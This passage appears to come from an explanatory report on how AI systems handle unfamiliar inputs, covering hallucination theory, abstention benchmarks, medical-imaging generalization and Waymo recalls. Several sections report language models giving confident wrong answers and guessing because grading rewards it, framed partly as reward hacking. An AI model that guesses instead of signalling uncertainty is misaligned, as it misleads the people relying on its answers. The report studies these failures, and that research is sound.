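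Both kinds of quiz mistake lead to false text. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement's probability is above the threshold, so the model must generate it fairly often. If the model rejects true statements, it must still assign some probability to low-rated statements, nearly all of which are false.

The term $\delta$ measures a form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own text and the share of real text made up of statements that the model rates above the threshold. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling all those probabilities up or down together. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but if real text nearly always states a date, its $\delta$ would be close to 1 and the bound would not imply any errors. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a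 model, but a model that imitates text full of birthdays will state birthdays too.

How many errors to expect depends on how many facts the model has missed. If the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text helps to work them out, the Good–Turing estimate applies, and the share of facts seen exactly once indicates how often a question will concern a fact never seen. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. For $N$ training examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

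$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million examples, the exact bound is 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data. They also describe an algorithm whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, which means that nobody can improve the bound much. Country capitals appear again and again in the text, so for them the bound is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

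Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of this bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year), varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from roughly 0 to 50%. It didn't reach 100% because miscalibration also rose, which loosens the bound. In practice, the singleton rate is better at predicting whether errors will rise or fall than how many there will be.

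Miao and Kearns also found that deliberate miscalibration can reduce hallucination. They trained a small language model on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared only once. Near the end of training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. With two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. They think the method works by steering the model towards statements it has learned well. It doesn't give the model a way to recognise a question it can't answer.

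Rare facts also explain only some of the errors. Authors publicise their articles on many web pages, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented them. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, though the word has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount mainly to models splitting words into tokens, which hides the individual letters. A detector for rare topics would not flag either request.

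### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, and it does reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage declining. Most of them award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so a model that guesses has an advantage. Web search can supply missing facts, but when a search fails, the same scoring still favours a guess.

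Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Cursor's reward for code suggestions works the same way with a threshold of 25%.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
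|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows the conflict on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They concede that this makes the test less like ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be.

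### Is the incentive argument right?

Training can make a model more or less likely to say "I don't know", because that answer is also a sequence of tokens. The difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows how much the rate of declining can vary between models that work in basically the same way. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because they are rewarded for guessing. It argues that a model only computes the next token, so it doesn't choose between answering and withholding an answer. On this view, incentives could change the style of the text but not the need to produce some. The description of the mechanism is correct, but the text a model produces can be "I don't know".

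More seriously, the theory gives two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but doesn't measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points this out and tries to separate the causes by comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no valid answer. The model's knowledge is about equally poor in both cases, but the honest answer differs. Human ratings may be a third cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over accuracy.

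Researchers also disagree about whether hallucinations are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on all inputs. But the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, including declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that models can decline when they are uncertain. A system that used a lookup table for a fixed set of questions, a calculator for arithmetic, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be very useful.

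OpenAI's reply depends on the model being uncertain whenever it lacks the answer. Penalizing errors can train a model to decline questions, but the model can pick out the ones it would get wrong only if something in its computation distinguishes them. Otherwise, it can avoid errors only by also declining questions it would have answered correctly.

### Signals of missing knowledge

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence of such a signal. Larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Post-training can weaken this calibration. In OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

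Free answers are harder to score because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways, which divides the probability among them. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by comparing meanings. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

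Here $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$. If ten answers all name Paris in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If five of ten answers give 3 July as a birthday, three give 15 June and two give 1 January, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model is making the dates up.

The method has the same weaknesses as an ensemble. Entropy is also high when a question has several good answers. When the language model answered a question about oil producers fifteen times, it named six countries, for an entropy of about 2 bits, but more than one of them was a defensible answer. If a model has learned a falsehood well enough to repeat it every time, the entropy is 0.

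The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler relative of this method on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted, and if not, the model declined. The published scores imply these approximate shares of questions:

| Model | Right, wrong, declined | With the check: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
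| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and only a seventh of its correct answers, so disagreement does help identify errors. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 less, perhaps because that model declined a third of the questions without it. Even among the answers that passed the check, about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's, 25% of GPT-5's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's were wrong. The check also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

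Other researchers look for the signal inside the model. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers $x$, which mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths $a_i(x)$ at zero for any given token, so each direction often corresponds to something that people can interpret. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions that were active almost exclusively on names the model knew, and others that were active on names it didn't know. When the researchers asked about a made-up athlete and artificially strengthened a "known name" direction, the model became more likely to invent facts about him. The direction therefore influences whether the model answers, which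 a mere correlation wouldn't show.

This comes close to a novelty signal, but only for names. A model may recognise Einstein's name even if its training data never included his shoe size. A question about what a well-known politician did last week also contains a familiar name, even though the event happened after the training cutoff. In both cases, a "known name" direction might make a false answer more likely.

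Models sometimes seem to have the information they need to decline a question but don't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, registered internally whether a problem was solvable but failed to decline the unsolvable ones. That failure fits the incentive argument, and better training might correct it. But changing how answers are scored wouldn't help if the model's internal activity doesn't distinguish a question it can't answer from one it can.

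### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 collections of questions that a careful person wouldn't answer directly. Some had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise, left out necessary details or depended on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, for which developers explicitly train such models. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

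Most of these questions test more than whether a model recognises unfamiliar input. "How long does the journey take?" cannot be answered without a destination, but nothing about it is unfamiliar. A model could do badly on such questions and still recognise unknown names quite well, or the reverse.

More recent figures from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, show large differences between models, as reported by the website Live in the Future. The test's hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of those it fails to answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions ($0.43 \times 0.86$). These second-hand figures deserve some caution,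 and newer models have appeared since. They still show that a strong model can have a high rate of confident errors, and that models of similar ability can have a lower one.

The SimpleQA experiment also tested whether models decline to answer when the question includes the penalty for an error. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but still answered far too many questions. With a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by declining every question. For someone who needs to know when to distrust an answer, this is stronger evidence than a low accuracy score, because the models were told the penalty and could have avoided it by declining.

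### Do the signals carry over to new topics?

A developer could train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which answers will be wrong. The classifier would need examples of right and wrong answers, so it would have its own training distribution. If all the examples were about films and athletes, it might fail on questions about medicines. Lee and Kang's image detectors had the same problem with new collections of images.

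In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate in advance whether they could answer a question correctly. The estimates carried over partly to new kinds of tasks but were poorly calibrated there. A confidence threshold chosen on general-knowledge questions could therefore let through too many wrong answers to legal questions.

*HalluSAE* (2026) suggests that how well a detector handles new subjects depends partly on which features it uses. The method uses a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 directions and links some of them to particular mistakes, such as replacing one number or name with another. The paper claims that these features remain more reliable than the model's raw internal activity when the subject changes. This is plausible, because a swapped number may look much the same inside the model whether the text is about medicine or history. But the claim comes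 from the method's developers and is only relative, so a detector using these features could still get worse on new topics.

Semantic entropy avoids part of the problem because it needs no labeled examples of errors. But someone still has to choose the entropy threshold for flagging an answer, and the right threshold may vary by subject. Ten summaries of a novel will differ more than ten attempts to name a capital, even if the model knows the novel well.

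### New games without instructions

A model that has never been given a person's birthday cannot work it out by reasoning, but it may be able to solve an unfamiliar task with skills it already has. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal from the results, and then plan a solution. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve all of the games. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, it reported that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%.

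By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation used its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that score with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between the two models' Standard harness scores, which still show a large improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

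The gap between the two harnesses suggests that memory was a large part of the difficulty. With its reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

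Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. On the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI. Astra took compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, so it adapted without changing its weights, as the customer-service agent did with its external memory.

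These results show that a frozen model can do more than repeat what it saw in training. It is harder to judge how much the games differed from Astra's training data, because outsiders can't inspect that data and OpenAI could have included similar puzzles. The foundation notes that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

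The benchmark reveals much less about whether a model recognises that something is new. Every game is unfamiliar by design, so a player never has to decide whether it is, and would lose nothing by treating every input as new. The games also respond to every action. In a separate test that let Astra write and run programs, it wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened in a maze game, and a wrong prediction exposed a rule it had misunderstood. When a model answers a question with an invented birthday, nothing in the question corrects it.

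Efficient exploration requires keeping track of which rules are still uncertain, so Astra must handle a limited form of ignorance well. To test whether this extends to recognising novelty, researchers could mix familiar games with new ones, or change a rule halfway through, and ask the model to report the change before its next move. They would have to score the report and the game separately, because a model could adapt to the new rule and win without mentioning it.

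## What happens when a deployed system meets something it was not trained for?

Suppose the cat walks into the warehouse. The robot might steer around it safely, even though its network has no label for cats. It might classify the cat as a box and try to pick it up, with nobody there to notice. It might stop and block the aisle until someone comes. Or it might correctly detect an obstacle and drive on anyway, because its program prioritizes something else. Deployed systems have produced all four outcomes, and the best documented cases come from hospital software and driverless taxis. The records rarely show whether a situation was absent from the training data, so some of these failures may have involved situations the system was trained on.

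### X-rays from another hospital

The loss in performance is easiest to measure when researchers move a model to a new place. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both. They kept X-rays from a third source, a group of hospitals in Indiana, for testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images. AUROC here measures how well a network separates images with pneumonia from images without it.

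| Trained on | New images from the same source | The other large source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Each single-source network did clearly worse on images from the other's source. Both also scored lower on the Indiana images, but chance could explain that, because only 39 of those 3,807 images showed pneumonia.

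Some of these differences may arise because one hospital's images are harder than another's, so it is fairer to compare both networks on the same test images. On Mount Sinai's images, the NIH network scored 0.107 lower than Mount Sinai's own, but on the NIH's images, the Mount Sinai network scored only 0.033 lower than the NIH's.

The 0.931 in the last row looks like a triumph for varied data, but the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. It did better on the mixture because the two hospitals had very different patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's images and about 1% of the NIH's. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without from the combined collection, there is a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, and a 2% chance of the reverse. In the remaining 25% of pairs, both come from the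 same hospital. A rule that ignored the lungs and simply ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore have an AUROC of about

$$0.73 + \frac{0.25}{2} \approx 0.86$$

since ties count half. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images. They also showed that a network could identify the hospital from an X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases at these two sites, so a pneumonia network could have used this shortcut.

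Zech and colleagues assembled training groups in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the cases were split unevenly between two hospitals. When the disease was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the networks scored higher on new patients from the same hospitals, but the improvement didn't carry over to patients in Indiana. The researchers caution that they couldn't fully assess what else might differ between hospitals.

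A doctor in Indiana would have had no warning of this, because the pneumonia network scores every X-ray, wherever it comes from. The network that identified hospitals had trained on labeled images from all three, so its results don't show that it would have flagged an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were highly accurate on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but poor on X-rays from other sources. The researchers attributed the gap to factors such as differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) reports that an existing model's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when it was retested on a larger, more recent set of images.

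Performance does not always fall so far when a system moves to new data. *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) describes a program that flags abnormal chest X-rays. Trained on one public collection and tested on another, it had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.831 for a version trained on the second collection. Both versions were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison fairer, but it covers only one move and comes from the program's developers.

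### A sepsis warning in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the medical records company Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), its AUROC in independent tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so such a model may partly predict what the staff know.

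Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. For each health system, they found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
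|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. But the thresholds differ greatly between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and the patients it missed would have had unremarkable scores. A hospital can discover this only by comparing the scores with its own patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without this check.

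Both versions use simpler methods than deep learning, so the problem of moving a model between hospitals isn't limited to neural networks. The second version did well after each hospital adjusted it using records of its own past patients. This suggests that local retraining works, but it doesn't show that the model can cope with an unfamiliar hospital.

### Does a better model at home do better elsewhere?

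*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models on familiar and shifted data, including new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photographs of wild animals. Accuracy on the shifted data rose closely in step with accuracy on the familiar data, across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. A developer who has to choose between models before knowing where they will be used can therefore take some guidance from their accuracy on familiar data.

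Models can lose accuracy on shifted data even when their scores there correlate strongly with their scores on familiar data. Suppose three models score 80%, 90% and 95% on familiar images and 60%, 72% and 78% on shifted ones. The ranking stays the same, but each model loses at least 17 percentage points. The developer should pick the third model, but would have to test it on shifted images to learn how much accuracy it loses.

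Miller and colleagues also found that the correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They propose an explanation based on a simplified theoretical model of the data, in which the correlation depends on how the shift changes the way features vary together.

The three pneumonia networks in the table rank in the same order on images from Indiana as on images from their own sources, although three networks and 39 cases of pneumonia are very weak evidence. But when Zech and colleagues deliberately made the disease more common in the images from one hospital, the networks scored higher on images from their own sources and no higher on those from Indiana. A higher score on familiar sources is a poor guide to performance elsewhere when it comes from a shortcut that works only on those sources.

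### Driving past the signs

NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024, which happened because the software in Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes failed to detect thin or partly fixed objects such as chains and gates. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated all the cars months before it issued the recall in 2025. It must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and issue a recall when it finds a safety defect, even if a software update has already fixed the problem.

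Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 over their behaviour around freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs on six occasions in April and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

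Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first would be a silent error, like the cat labeled "box". The second would be a bad decision about a zone the software had recognised, so a better novelty signal wouldn't have prevented it. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, which also shows the drawback of a fleet that shares its software.

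Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update, which reached all the affected cars by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and changed the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, which no longer requires certainty.

The problem came back within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them in the state. Waymo then stopped them nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, and was still working on a remedy in late November.

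Waymo left the space for the cause blank in the June filing, so there is no confirmation there that the cars had never trained on closed lanes. The company's training data surely included traffic cones and roadworks. The errors could still have come from an unusual arrangement of familiar objects or from a poor choice of priorities, and an outsider can't tell which.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

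On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote employee a request to confirm its decision. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

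CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes a later hearing where city officials discussed 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections, some of which allegedly blocked emergency vehicles. If each case involved one crossing, the failure rate was about 0.9%, compared with 7,000 successful crossings. The failures all happened on the same day, on streets that were already jammed. The same rate might be tolerable if the failures were scattered over a year, since other traffic could usually get past a single stopped car.

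The software had instructions for dark traffic lights, and Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages. This outage was unusual because it affected so many cars at once. An OOD detector that examined one junction at a time would have had no basis for a different alarm than in a smaller outage. Its alarms might even have made the delays worse by prompting more requests for help.

Accounts differ on how much the communications network contributed. Waymo emphasises the backlog of requests, while CBS News reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the autonomous-vehicle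 researcher Philip Koopman, who wants companies to prove that their cars could handle an earthquake.

Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". This should reduce needless stops, but it also removes some checks that might catch a mistake. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote employees had corrected a wrong decision, which Waymo doesn't report in its post.

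### Slowing down and driving into the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water possibly too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* adds that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

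The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo said that after detecting such a flood on a faster road, the defective software might slow the car but not stop it. In this case, the perception system produced a usable warning, but the car still responded incorrectly.

A detector can at best supply a probability $q$ that the water is too deep. What the car should do also depends on two costs: $C_{\text{flood}}$, the harm from driving into deep water, and $C_{\text{stop}}$, the harm from stopping for water it could have crossed. Stopping is the better choice if

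$$q\,C_{\text{flood}} > (1-q)\,C_{\text{stop}}$$

Suppose $q$ is 10%, driving into deep water does 100 units of harm, and a needless stop does 5. The car should stop, because the expected harm is 10 from driving on and 4.5 from stopping. If the developers put the harm of a needless stop at 20 units, perhaps because a car behind might crash into a stopped taxi, the expected harm from stopping rises to 18 and the car drives on. The detector's output is the same in both cases. Waymo's filing gives no cause for the defect, but a misjudged trade-off of this kind is a plausible explanation because the defect affected only faster roads, where stopping is more dangerous.

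On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, and began work on a permanent solution. This first remedy didn't change how the cars respond to water. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) describes the opposite problem in November, when heavy rain flooded streets and cars got stuck in traffic. Standing still is usually safer than driving into a flood, but it can block a road that other people urgently need.

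The same pattern appeared around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing red lights and then moved off before the lights went out. The cars had evidently detected something that required a stop. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after the company said it had installed the update.

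The other recall of November 2026, which also covered 4,488 vehicles, followed a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car obeyed an officer's signal, but then something blocked its view of him. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondary account of the filing, the officer had signalled the car to stop, and passing traffic hid him. The junction then looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. If that account is right, the car recognized the signal but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight. A detector that checked each camera image separately would probably have missed the danger, because a clear junction is a very familiar sight in driving.

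### A low crash rate alongside repeated failures

Waymo's own safety data shows a very good record on average. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Waymo also reports an 82% reduction in all crashes with injuries.

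These figures come from Waymo itself, though it publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison between its cars and human drivers is possible. It can't adjust for the time of day, for example, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Even so, such gaps alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

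A system can fail repeatedly and still have a low crash rate, because rare events contribute little to an average. Mislabeled cats barely changed the warehouse network's test score for the same reason. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. In the spring, the company told the Los Angeles Times that it provided over half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). At that rate, the incidents happened about once every 260,000 trips. None of the 11 caused an injury, so they would add nothing to the injury figures, however dangerous they were for the people working in those lanes.

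The overall figure is also weaker evidence about a single place or condition. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, which it counts as a 100% reduction. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers, at 0.22 such crashes per million miles, would be expected to have 1.9 over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of having none would be $e^{-1.9}$, or about 15%.

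The human benchmark excludes freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened, so the 95% figure can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there.

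## How do operators manage without a reliable novelty signal?

Operators rely on many measures that either keep unfamiliar inputs away from the system or limit the harm when one gets through. For example, a warehouse manager can keep the doors shut so that the robot seldom encounters a cat, which its network still can't recognise. Most of these measures still require detecting something, but an open door is far easier to detect than novelty in general.

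### Limits on where and when the system runs

An operator can restrict a system to its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. For the robot, these might be closed doors, working lights and a dry floor. A door contact, a light meter and a moisture sensor can check these conditions, so nobody has to define what makes an image unfamiliar. Waymo took this approach after the flood in San Antonio by limiting when and where its cars could drive.

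Hodge and colleagues point out that the model covers only part of the permitted domain. A robot behind closed doors can still meet a cat that slept in the building overnight or a balloon from an office party. The system may also leave its domain unnoticed, since that is hard to recognise in a complex environment. Hodge and colleagues suggest using OOD detection to recognise it. A thermometer can reveal frost, but no instrument that simple shows whether the water on the road ahead is too deep to cross. Written limits can therefore replace novelty recognition only for conditions that somebody has listed and a sensor can measure.

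Limiting a system's behaviour also helps. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone whose developers collect training data on slow, cautious flights. If the drone later flies aggressively, its encounters with others no longer resemble those in the data, and its predictions can become dangerously inaccurate. Flying slowly keeps its inputs more familiar but makes deliveries slower.

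### Checks that don't depend on the network

A laser sensor can stop the robot whenever anything comes within a metre, whatever label the network gives it. This protects a cat that the network has labeled "box", as long as the robot is only passing by. To pick up the "box", the robot has to come closer than a metre, so the rule can't apply. A scale in the gripper could then check the weight against the warehouse's records and make the robot put down a "box" that weighs four kilograms when its recorded weight is nine. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a network's planned grasp with one computed by an older, simpler method.

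Such checks are most useful if they fail in different situations from the network. Suppose the camera system and the laser each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both fail on the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one obstacle in 10,000 is a sheet of clean glass, which both miss, they fail together a hundred times as often.

The robot also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. A drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable might land on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues add that the monitor should account for the consequences of an error, because overlooking a distant bird matters much less than overlooking a nearby tree.

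The gauge-reading robot built by Ho and colleagues responds differently to known failures and anomalies. If it recognises a known failure, it records the gauge and returns to it later. If it classifies a distant, blurry view as an anomaly, it zooms in and tries again. It couldn't choose between these responses using only a novelty alarm.

Their most reliable score measured how far the next video frame differed from the model's prediction. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the calibration videos, the system classified a video on average about 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a person could see the outcome. But it was right for only 76–89% of videos, depending on the category, compared with about 91% at a 90% threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold to the highest calibration score, the system recognised none of the 53 anomalies. On the actual robot, each classification took about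 three minutes, which is acceptable for reading a gauge but far too long for avoiding a cat. The delay was mainly because the models ran on a remote computer.

### Handing cases to people

If the robot stops and asks a person whenever its detector raises an alarm, someone has to answer. At 20 seconds each, the roughly 500 false alarms among a shift's 10,000 images take up 35% of an eight-hour shift. Some alarms arrive while the person is still busy with another, and the average wait is roughly

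$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $s$ is the time per case and $\rho$ the share of the shift that the work takes up. This is a standard queueing result for cases that arrive at random and vary in length. With one robot the wait is about 11 seconds, and with two it is 45. With three robots, there is more than eight hours of work in an eight-hour shift, so the backlog grows until the shift ends.

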